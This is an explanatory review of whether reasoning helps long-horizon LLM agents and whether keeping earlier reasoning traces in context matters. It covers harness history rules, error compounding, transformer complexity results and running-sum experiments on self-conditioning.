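# Reasoning before acting in long-horizon LLM agents: whether it helps, and what keeping earlier reasoning in context does

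## How an agent reasons, acts and carries its history

A large language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. By itself it can answer a question, but it can't open a file or run a test. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, the result comes back as text, and the model chooses again. Coding assistants and web-research tools work this way. They now take on *long-horizon* tasks, which need many steps that depend on one another, so a mistake at step 5 can spoil step 50.

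Most such agents can write out some reasoning before they act. This takes time and money, and the text accumulates. Whether reasoning makes an agent more successful or steadier over a long task is a separate question from whether the old reasoning is worth keeping once the agent has acted on it.

### The loop

An agent might be asked to repair a program. The first call to the model contains the task, some general instructions and a list of tools. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a command that runs the program's tests. The *harness*, the software around the model, runs the command, collects the output and calls the model again with a longer input. A *step* is one model call, the action it produces and the result, and a *trajectory* is all the steps of one attempt. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, or when the harness hits a limit on steps or time.

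The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) point out in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that the calls are independent but the agent's decisions build on each other, so the *context* (everything the harness puts into a call) has to carry the history. The model can recover what the harness leaves out only by looking it up again with a tool. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, counts context management as part of the agent's environment, alongside the tools. In training, the model has to act well on the context it receives, whether the harness has only added to the history, truncated it or rewritten it.

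### Switching reasoning on, and turning it up

A *reasoning mode* is a setting in which the model writes explicit reasoning before its action or answer. The text of that reasoning is the *reasoning trace*. *Reasoning effort* is a further setting that makes the model reason more or less. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" and "minimal" up to "max", though not every model accepts every level, and the model still spends fewer tokens on easy tasks than on hard ones at any given level. The controls that Anthropic's *Thinking* describes are a little different: one parameter governs whether the company's Claude models think before answering, and another governs how much work goes into the whole response, thinking included. (OpenAI also uses the phrase "reasoning mode" for the choice between its standard service and a costlier "pro" one, which is a different thing.)

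Turning off a model's thinking mode does not necessarily stop it from reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model with a switch between thinking and not thinking, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With thinking on, it solved 63% and wrote about 11,400 tokens per problem. With thinking off, it solved 24% but still wrote about 4,100 tokens, more than twice as many as an older Qwen model with no thinking mode. The space for reasoning was empty, but the visible answer contained reasoning, including "wait" and second thoughts. Another model, used to classify such answers from three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, found reasoning in 92–100% of them. An on/off comparison with a model like this one therefore compares a lot of reasoning with less reasoning.

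The comparison can't be made with some of the strongest current models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the "none" level, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests to disable thinking.

### From prompted thoughts to trained reasoning

The practice of reasoning between actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* started from an ordinary agent, which could search an encyclopedia or click on a page, and added language to its possible actions. This new kind of action, called a *thought*, changed nothing in the outside world and returned no result. By definition, it also stayed in the context, where it could support later reasoning and actions.

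The researchers used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without special training. They gave it a few handwritten worked examples with thoughts placed among the actions, and it continued in the same style. For comparison, they removed the thoughts from the examples. Including thoughts brought small gains on two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, where each question draws on two or more Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and 25.7% with actions alone. On the fact-checking benchmark Fever, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%. The method became famous for its results in a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, where it beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively.

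In the same paper, prompting for thoughts and actions together did worst of the four methods on HotpotQA with the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. It became the best only after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories. When the researchers examined failed HotpotQA attempts by hand, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, compared with 16% of failures for a model that reasoned without acting. Often the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, even though it had those thoughts in its context.

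*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on the same household game in which OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better when the worked examples did not interleave reasoning with action. Replacing the thoughts with weaker or even irrelevant guidance left success unchanged or improved it. If that's right, some of ReAct's gains came from the worked examples and had little to do with what the thoughts contained.

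Developers no longer rely on worked examples for this. They train models to reason at length unprompted, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that reach a good result. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the path from chatbots that answered in a single pass, through these reasoning models, to agents.

The first reasoning models were developed for chat. A reasoning trace could run to thousands of tokens and often had little to do with the user's next question, so developers discarded it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) describes models trained to work without earlier reasoning in ordinary conversation. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the company's software also removed old traces to save room in the context.

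Discarding earlier reasoning works badly for tool use. DeepSeek designed its R1 model to discard its reasoning as soon as a second round of messages arrived. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that when the same rule was applied to an agent, the model worked through the whole problem again at every tool call.

### Two rules for the history

Write Hₜ for the history in the context at step t. H₁ is just the task, the instructions and the tool descriptions. At step t the model first writes reasoning rₜ on the basis of Hₜ, then an action aₜ on the basis of Hₜ and rₜ together, and the environment returns a result oₜ. What happens next depends on the harness. Under *retained reasoning*,

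Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and under *stripped reasoning*,

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ)

where the plus sign means "append". *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives both rules in nearly this form.

The reasoning rₜ shapes the action aₜ under both rules. A stripped agent still reasons before every action, but it can't read that reasoning afterwards.

Many products follow a rule somewhere between these two, based on the user's request. A request means one message from the user plus everything the agent does until it gives its final answer, which may be a hundred tool calls later. Under *retention within a request*, traces stay in the context while the tool calls continue and are removed once the request is over. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* prescribes this rule for the company's open-weight models. Under *retention across requests*, the traces also stay after the user's next message,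 as they do for tool-using agents in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The two rules have the same effect when an agent works all night on one instruction, but differ once the user sends a follow-up such as "now do the other module as well".

Some harnesses pass tool results to the model as user messages. A model that drops its earlier reasoning at each new user message will then drop it at every step, even if the agent is supposed to retain it. DeepSeek's engineers name two such harnesses, Roo Code and Terminus, and recommend using non-thinking models with them.

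### A cause ruled out at step 3

Suppose an agent has to find out why an online shop sometimes prints wrong totals on its invoices. At step 1 it runs the tests, which show that only invoices for guests (customers without an account) are wrong. At step 2 it reads the code for the price cache, which stores recent prices to save time and serves only account holders. At the start of step 3 the agent concludes from these two facts that an outdated price in the cache can't be the cause, since guests never reach the cache. It then spends eight steps rewriting the code that rounds prices, but the tests still fail. At step 12 it needs another possible cause, and an outdated price in a cache is the kind of fault that produces occasional wrong totals.

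| Step | In the context at step 12, retained | In the context at step 12, stripped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning; test command; output: only guest invoices fail | Test command; output: only guest invoices fail |
| 2 | Reasoning; command to open the cache code; the code | Command to open the cache code; the code |
| 3 | Reasoning: guests never reach the cache, so it is not the cause; command to open the rounding code; the code | Command to open the rounding code; the code |
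| 4–11 | Reasoning; edits; failing tests | Edits; failing tests |

The agent that keeps its earlier reasoning in context can reread its conclusion. The agent whose reasoning was removed still has the two facts behind that conclusion, and can work it out again if it connects two outputs from ten steps back. Otherwise, it might guess that it had some reason for leaving the cache alone, or it might start editing the cache, which takes several steps and may break code that worked.

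Keeping earlier reasoning in context can also carry errors forward. Suppose the deduction at step 3 was wrong, because guest invoices do reach the cache through a discount table that the agent never opened. An agent that retains its reasoning then reaches step 12 with a confident false statement in its context, which can lead to more mistakes. An agent whose earlier reasoning was stripped doesn't have that statement in its context, so it considers the question afresh.

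The difference between the two agents may also disappear. If the agent had switched the cache off at step 4 and run the tests again, the output would have shown the same failures, and both rules keep that output in the history. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of the problem on the distinction between plans and conclusions that exist only in the reasoning trace and those the agent has moved into code, files or tool outputs, which are *externalised state*. How much stripping hurts ought to depend on how much of what the agent has worked out exists only in the trace when it is removed.

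### Measuring success and stability

The two agents in the example might both repair the invoices in the end, so a comparison needs more than one number.

*Success rate* is the share of attempts that end with the task done, usually according to an automatic test. (Some benchmarks give partial credit and report an average score instead.)

*Trajectory length* is the number of steps in an attempt. Tokens need a separate count, since an agent whose earlier reasoning is stripped from context could take as many steps as one that retains it but write twice as much in each. A shorter trajectory is not always better, because an agent that gives up at step 5 also has a short one. Counting only successful attempts excludes such cases but skews the comparison, because the weaker agent's successes will mostly be on easy tasks.

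*Variation between runs* is how much the outcome changes when the same agent repeats a task under the same settings. It arises because a model normally draws each token at random from a range of likely ones, and a different word at step 2 can lead to a different file at step 3. Suppose two agents each score 50% on average, but one solves the same half of the tasks every time while the other has an even chance on each task. Over four runs, the first succeeds all four times on half of the tasks, and the second does so on about 6% of them. The average score doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who has to rely on the agent.

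Chance also makes scores harder to compare. On 100 tasks with one run each, a score near 50% can have a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points from chance alone, and the difference between two such scores can have one of up to 7. A 3-point lead on such a test is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging four runs, as MiniMax's team does for several of its coding benchmarks, halves these standard deviations, but the average alone doesn't show how much the runs differed.

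### Three questions

An agent's designer must decide whether the model should write any reasoning rₜ before a given action, how long that reasoning should be, and whether to include it in the next step's history, Hₜ₊₁.

The first question comes up at every step. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of an agent that has to work out the revenue from a sale and compare it with a monthly average in a database. In one version, the model reasons once at the start, then makes both tool calls and answers without reasoning again. In the other, it reasons again after each result, which is called *interleaved thinking*. Some developers, including MiniMax and DeepSeek, also use that term for keeping the reasoning in the history, so a claim that interleaved thinking helps may concern the first question, the third or both.

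Experiments can also confuse the effect of reasoning before acting with the effect of keeping earlier reasoning in context. When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from their prompts, the action-only agent could neither think before acting nor read earlier thoughts. The difference in score combines both effects, and the comparison doesn't show how large each one is. Separating them requires a third agent that reasons at every step but has that reasoning removed from its context afterward. Even if removing old reasoning does no harm, it may still have been essential when the agent chose its action.

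The best level of reasoning effort may depend on whether the agent keeps its earlier reasoning. An agent that loses its traces may need to reason longer at each step to recover what it had already worked out, as DeepSeek's engineers found. If the agent keeps its traces, long reasoning gradually fills the context window. At 2,000 tokens of reasoning per step, a hundred steps leave 200,000 tokens of old reasoning in the history, more than MiniMax-M2's context window of about 192,000 tokens.

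## What theory predicts about reasoning over many steps

Reasoning that takes up this much context can still be worthwhile if it makes each step slightly more reliable, because small differences in reliability grow large over a long task.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. It then completes two steps with probability p × p, and t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the length H that it completes with probability s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms:

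H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and uses it to explain why tiny gains in accuracy per step can matter so much. For a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), p = 0.99 gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps, and p = 0.999 gives about 693.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 90% probability |
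|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Most of the benefit of reasoning may therefore not show up in a short test. If reasoning raises per-step accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99, success on a 10-step task goes from 82% to 90%, but on a 100-step task it goes from 13% to 37%.

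Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, since real agents break both of its assumptions. Accuracy may decline during an attempt. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by a hundredth of a percentage point per step, the chance of success falls to 50% at about 54 steps instead of 69. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent makes no errors on half of all tasks, while on the other half its accuracy per step is 0.98. Its average accuracy on the first step is still 0.99, but it completes 69 steps 62% of the time, and its success rate never falls below 50%, however long the tasks get.

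Suppose the agent notices and fixes a fraction r of its errors before they do lasting harm. The chance of a fatal error at each step is then (1 − p)(1 − r). If we ignore the extra steps that repairs take, an agent with p = 0.99 that repairs nine errors in ten gets as far as one with p = 0.999 that repairs none. So reasoning could let an agent complete longer tasks either by preventing errors or by helping the agent find them afterwards. Whether one mistake leads to another matters only if the agent can repair mistakes, because otherwise the attempt fails at the first one.

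### Why writing adds computation

The theoretical case for reasoning before acting starts from how transformers work, since nearly all large language models are transformers. To produce one token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the context at once, using only the output of the layer below, so a longer context adds parallel computation but hardly any sequential computation. To do more sequential computation, the model has to write tokens. Each new token goes back in at the bottom layer, and the next pass can build on it, so a reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 passes in a row.

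Complexity theorists treat a single pass through a transformer as a *shallow circuit*, a network of simple logic gates whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. The formal class, TC⁰, allows AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and their number may grow only polynomially with the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a constant-depth transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

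A reasoning trace has to be long enough to add much computational power, though. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input length gives the model more power on inherently sequential problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with logarithmically many steps remains inside TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer with no limit on its trace can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

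Researchers have proved that a shallow circuit can compute anything a transformer computes in a single pass, but they can often only conjecture that a particular problem is beyond such circuits. For example, *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. A transformer that answers immediately can't solve this in general if standard assumptions of complexity theory hold.

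*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to existing models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. It proves that a transformer can't beat this ceiling, whatever its training, if its trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content, such as filler or a restatement of the question.

One test task was to combine a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128. Erasing what they had written reduced accuracy to one in 60, the level of guessing. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the reasoning trace lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the trace's tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing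 it, but shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy.

Some of that loss may occur because the model no longer has a result it had written down, rather than because it can't compute that result. When the researchers kept only the beginning of a trace, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that beginning already stated the answer.

A single pass can also do quite a lot. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations that Google's Gemma 3 models can carry out between one written token and the next. At full context length, the bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Context length accounts for only 340 of those 11,662 operations, and doubling it would add 20. It is unknown how much of this depth a trained model uses.

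An agent that acts without reasoning can still use more than one pass over a task, because its actions are text too, their results return to the context, and any program it runs does serial work. The theory therefore predicts only that reasoning should help when the agent has a lot to work out between a result and the next action, and help little when the next action is clear from the result. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a similar split, in which only benchmarks with inherently serial problems gained from written steps.

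The prediction is even weaker for keeping earlier reasoning in context. He et al. erased traces before the model answered, whereas an agent whose earlier reasoning is removed loses each trace only after it has acted, and it can reason again at the next step. The same paper proves that a model can read the answer off a finished trace in a single pass, so an agent that keeps the trace doesn't have to redo the work. An agent without the trace should need more tokens, but should lose accuracy only if it skips the work or reaches a different result the second time.

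### What retained reasoning might do

A retained trace could help in at least four ways. All are hypotheses, but experiments can distinguish between them because each depends on different parts of the trace.

The simplest explanation is that the trace stores facts the agent has worked out, such as the conclusion about the cache in the invoice example, so the agent doesn't have to derive them again. If that is all the trace does, a short list of conclusions should work as well as the full trace. The shuffling result supports this explanation, since the models could still find the answer when the sentences were out of order.

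Keeping earlier reasoning in context might also help the agent stick to one plan. A model samples its reasoning, so it can reach different plans from the same facts. Suppose there are two sound ways to restructure a program, and the model picks the first 90% of the time when it reasons afresh. The chance that it picks the first ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so over ten steps it will probably switch at some point and may leave the program half in one design and half in the other. The agent can infer much of the plan from the edits already in its history, so it should switch less often than this. Agents whose earlier reasoning is removed should still change plans more often than those that keep it, particularly when several plans are about equally good, and a one-line statement of the plan should be enough to prevent this.

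The trace also records why the agent acted as it did. If a test fails at step 30, rereading the reasoning from step 8 can help the agent see that it had assumed all prices were in euros. This would raise the repair rate r in the calculation above without changing p. Agents with and without their old reasoning should then make their first error equally early, but those with it should recover faster. An experimenter could test this by planting the same faulty edit in both histories, including the reasoning behind it in only one, and counting the steps until each agent finds the fault.

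Finally, the content of the trace might matter less than the format. A model trained on histories that include its earlier reasoning may do worse on histories without it because they look unfamiliar. If so, the effect of removing the reasoning should depend on how the model was trained, and a model trained on histories without reasoning should do better with them. Sinha and colleagues saw something similar with models that reasoned only because the prompt told them to. These models stopped reasoning altogether when the researchers removed earlier reasoning from the history.

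Keeping old reasoning in context could also do harm through *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and after a run of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. If this is right, accuracy should fall as the share of errors in the history rises, even when the history's length stays the same. Sinha and colleagues found this when they had models keep a running sum without reasoning. Deleting old reasoning would remove only some of the errors, because wrong actions and their results stay in the history.

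Old reasoning can also reduce the influence of relevant information. A transformer uses *attention* to weigh how much each earlier token should influence the current one, and the weights add up to 1. As a simplified case, suppose one relevant token has half the weight and 1,000 irrelevant tokens share the rest equally. Adding 9,000 irrelevant tokens with the same scores before normalization as the first 1,000 cuts the relevant token's weight to about 9%. Trained models can learn to focus more sharply than this, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments. The effect should appear even when everything in the history is correct, and irrelevant padding of the same length should do at least as much harm as old reasoning.

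### Does step-by-step reasoning commit too early?

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection, that reasoning one step at a time is the wrong way to handle a long task. They model a reasoning agent as greedy, meaning that it scores the available actions and takes the one with the highest score. In their central proof, the agent scores action a above action b, and they construct a world in which a leads to no reward and b leads, one step later, to a reward of size M. The greedy agent takes a and gets nothing, while an agent that looks one step ahead takes b. Since M can be as large as we like, so can the greedy agent's loss.

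The proof is correct, but the link to language models is an assumption. A written trace can describe later consequences ("if I delete this table, the monthly report will fail"), in which case the score already reflects them. The proof also allows the environment to be designed to exploit the score's weakness. The paper uses a similar construction to prove that an agent looking k steps ahead can miss every reward if the rewards are always just beyond those k steps. Any planner with limited foresight can therefore do badly in the worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often real tasks resemble that case.

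The experiments are more informative. An agent had to answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a network, and the part it could see always contained a path to the answer. The experiments compared four ways of choosing a move. The single-step agent took the link with the best score, beam search kept the eight best partial paths by the same kind of score, and lookahead simulated two steps. FLARE, the paper's own method, simulated several short sequences of future moves, used their outcomes to revise the value of the first move, and planned again after every move.

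| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Reached the answer after a first error |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Looking ahead clearly helped here, but the trap figures exaggerate the difference. An action counted as a trap only if it ranked near the top on the score that the single-step agent follows, so that agent was bound to choose many traps. The recovery figures are better evidence. Even so, lookahead and FLARE could simulate moves in a fully specified network, while an agent repairing an unfamiliar program has no complete model to simulate. The experiment also compared methods of choosing actions and didn't test an agent that did no reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning makes agents worse.

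Another result in the same paper suggests that not all reasoning is greedy. On ALFWorld, the household game from the original ReAct experiments, a ReAct agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks and ReAct with FLARE in 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search. The test had 200 tasks, so the last two scores differ by less than one task. Wang and colleagues credit the trained model with partial lookahead. It seems that training can add at least some foresight to step-by-step reasoning.

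### Is long reasoning unstable?

Two papers from February 2026 go further and propose that reasoning has a built-in maximum length. In *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Liao (2026) considers the advantage that a model's internal state gives in telling whether the correct conclusion is "true" or "false". Liao assumes that each step leaves at most a fixed fraction η < 1 of this advantage, so at most ηᴸ of it remains after L steps. With η = 0.95, for example, an advantage of 0.5 drops below 0.1 within 32 steps.

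The exponential decay follows immediately from the shrinkage, which Liao says is assumed rather than derived. For an agent that retains its full history, the assumption looks wrong if the "state" includes the context. The context at step t + 1 contains everything in the context at step t, including any evidence about the right answer. The model may use that evidence less well as the context grows, but how much less has to be measured. The theorem also leaves out external signals that could reduce the accumulated uncertainty, such as the result a coding agent gets each time it runs a test.

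Liao's experiments don't test whether a language model's reasoning decays with length. Most are simulations without a language model. In the others, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o explored a text-based game, but Liao stored each model's choice for a given room and set of actions and reused it whenever both recurred. The choices therefore couldn't get worse as the history grew, and an agent that returned to a room with the same options repeated its move. A version with periodic resets and a rule against repeating moves explored more rooms, which is good evidence that breaking loops helps.

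Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. Liao's argument needs differences between states to fade, while theirs needs small deviations from an ideal line of reasoning to grow. Each step multiplies a deviation by at most μ, where μ is greater than 1, and random sampling adds noise with variance σ². Starting from no error, the variance after N steps is at most

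σ² (μ²ᴺ − 1) / (μ² − 1)

The researchers call the N at which this expression reaches the largest tolerable error the maximum effective length. But the expression is an upper bound, so the true error at that N could be far smaller. Under the model's assumptions, reasoning stays within tolerance at least up to that N, which makes it a lower bound on the effective length, not a maximum. The derivation doesn't establish that reasoning fails beyond it. If μ is less than 1, the bound levels off at σ² / (1 − μ²), and there may be no limit at all. In the paper's own calibration on a Llama model, errors shrink as long as the model's attention stays focused.

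The paper's practical proposal, Halo, monitors how widely the model's attention is spread. When the accumulated spread gets too large, Halo has the model summarise its verified progress, discards the earlier reasoning and continues from the summary. This beat ordinary step-by-step prompting on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, but the size of the gain is unclear. One table gives a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 12.5% with ordinary prompting and 42.7% with Halo, while another gives 76.8% and 83.4%. None of the ten models in the main tests was a trained reasoning model. If the gain is real, it fits the idea that the conclusions are most of what's worth keeping from a trace. The gain could occur even if reasoning had no fixed limit.

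The performance of trained reasoning models is also evidence against a short, universal limit. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps in a single call with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, the compounding formula would imply an error rate of at most about one in 10,000 steps. Each step only involved looking up a number and adding it, and a model could in theory do much of that in parallel, so the limit for harder reasoning may be much lower.

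## Controlled tests of long execution with the plan supplied

The running-sum task behind the GPT-5 figure requires no planning. Sinha and colleagues designed it that way because failures on ordinary long tasks are hard to interpret. An agent that books a bad flight may have compared the wrong things, or it may have compared the right things but misread the ninth price. The researchers call carrying out a plan *execution*, and they wanted to know how long a model can keep doing it when it already has the plan and all the facts.

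### Three rounds of the running sum

At the start, the model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and a few worked examples. In each round it receives one word. It has to look up the word's number, add it to the total so far and answer with the new total and nothing else. With three entries from the paper's own prompt, an attempt might begin like this:

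| Round | Word | Its number | Correct total | Answer of a model that slips once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alone | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | doubt | −64 | −18 | −16 |
| 3 | adult | 84 | 66 | 68 |

The model makes a mistake in round 2, then correctly adds 84 to its own wrong total in round 3. The paper scores this in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of attempts with no mistake so far, so this attempt counts as failed from round 2 onwards. *Round accuracy* ("turn accuracy" in the paper) depends only on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so round 3 counts as right. Because carried-over errors don't count, a fall in round accuracy means the model is making new mistakes more often.

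### How far models get without reasoning

The researchers first ran the task with reasoning off, on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the two smallest models got the first round right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 rounds. By the compounding formula, a 50% chance of completing 15 rounds without an error corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per round.

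Larger models lasted longer, and the gains didn't seem to shrink with size, though no family had more than four sizes to compare. Greater knowledge can't explain this, because the dictionary is in the context and the sums are easy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large models may contain redundant circuits whose errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this by drawing several answers from Gemma3 12B and taking the most common one, but it helped only a little.

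The models had difficulty combining the operations. They remained almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. When they had to add a given number to a running total, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up. Some of the errors came from the test's rules, which allowed no written reasoning. Qwen3-8B often wrote its working inside the answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90", and this counted as a mistake.

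A small model can keep track of a number for much longer if the update is trivial. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and had it number each one, again without reasoning. The model made no counting errors in 20 runs (8,000 steps), and none when Serval repeated the runs on a second machine. But when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. Errors in processing the record itself hardly changed, so the running count was apparently much easier to disturb than the work on the current record.

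### Several additions in one call

A round can also contain several words, so the model has to do several additions before it answers. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words each model could add up in one call with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond six words. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four, while R1, DeepSeek's reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100.

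Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176, far ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (432), Grok 4 (384) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (120). These figures are from 2025, and all four developers have since released stronger models. The size of the gap between reasoning and answering directly has lasted better than the individual figures.

To rule out parallel addition, the researchers repeated the test by having models multiply a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, a task most theorists believe needs sequential work. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but with it they multiplied considerably longer chains. The failure with two matrices is weak evidence about the effect of chain length, though, because a single matrix product already takes eight multiplications and four additions.

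Reasoning didn't make model size irrelevant. With reasoning on and ten words per round, larger models still lasted for more rounds.

### A long history or a bad one

In the runs without reasoning, round accuracy fell over successive rounds. The growing context or the growing number of mistakes in it could explain this. In a natural run the two increase together, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose how many were wrong.

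Suppose a model has 98% accuracy in round 1. If its accuracy in round 100 is 90% after a history with no errors, the loss of 8 points comes from the length of the history. If it drops to 60% when half of the earlier answers are wrong, the further loss of 30 points comes from the errors, because the history is as long as before. (These numbers are invented.)

The experiment showed both decay with length and self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at round 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, so scale didn't eliminate self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues think this may be a side effect of larger models' greater ability to pick up patterns from examples in their context, since a series of wrong answers is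 also a pattern.

A wrong final answer isn't evidence of self-conditioning, because the model may have carried an earlier error forward without making new ones. Serval planted one error in the ledger task by raising the count in the model's last answer by 10. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later it was still exactly 10 too high. It had made no new errors, so its round accuracy would have been perfect. When Serval put the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. This doesn't contradict the running-sum result, because one planted error is a much weaker test than a history full of them, and adding 1 is very easy.

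The same problem affects *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), which attributes over 70–90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier responses. GPT-4o sorted the errors by cause, and that share combines old mistakes carried forward with new mistakes made under their influence.

### What reasoning changed

Sinha and colleagues then repeated the planted-error test on Qwen3 models with thinking on. Accuracy at round 100 was now about the same however many errors they planted, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They write that thinking "fixes self-conditioning".

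In this test, however, the researchers removed the reasoning trace from the history after each round (stripped reasoning, in the terms used for agents). At round 100, the model had the dictionary, all the words so far and its 99 earlier answers in context, but none of its earlier reasoning.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Alternatively, removing old traces may have reduced the influence of earlier rounds, so that the model treated each round as a new problem. In the traces they read, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

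A model that ignores its earlier answers can get the right total only by adding up all the numbers again from round 1. It could do so here because every word was still in the history, and a good reasoning model can do 100 additions in one call. If that's what happened, the models kept old mistakes out of their totals by redoing the whole task in every round. An agent that has spent 99 steps on a repair often can't do that, because some of what it worked out may exist only in its reasoning.

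The experiment supports reasoning before the current action, because with the same kind of errors in the history, models that reasoned were stable while models that didn't reason got worse. It provides no evidence for keeping earlier reasoning, since no Qwen3 model in the test kept any. If the second explanation is right, removing the traces was part of what kept the reasoning models stable. Keeping the traces also had little chance of helping in this task, because the only result worth saving from a trace was the total, which the model had already written in its answer.

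The closest thing to a test with retained reasoning used Gemma3 models that reasoned only when prompted. These models stop reasoning if their earlier traces are missing, so the researchers had to leave the traces in. Changing only an answer would have made it contradict the reasoning above it, so to plant errors they used a program to write complete traces with faulty steps. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

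| Models | Reasoning before each answer | Earlier reasoning in the history | Effect of planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Gemma3 and larger models | None | None existed | Accuracy fell |
| Gemma3 | Prompted | Kept | Accuracy fell |
| Qwen3 | Trained by reinforcement learning | Removed | Accuracy stayed about the same |

The models, their training and the treatment of the history all differ between the last two rows. Any of these differences could explain the result, so we can't conclude from these rows that old reasoning does harm. A proper test would run the Qwen3 reasoning models with their traces left in, once with correct traces and once with faulty ones.

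Telling models to verify their previous total before each new addition didn't reliably help either. Gemma3 did better at first, but it filled its context window sooner and its performance collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

### When the errors are worked solutions

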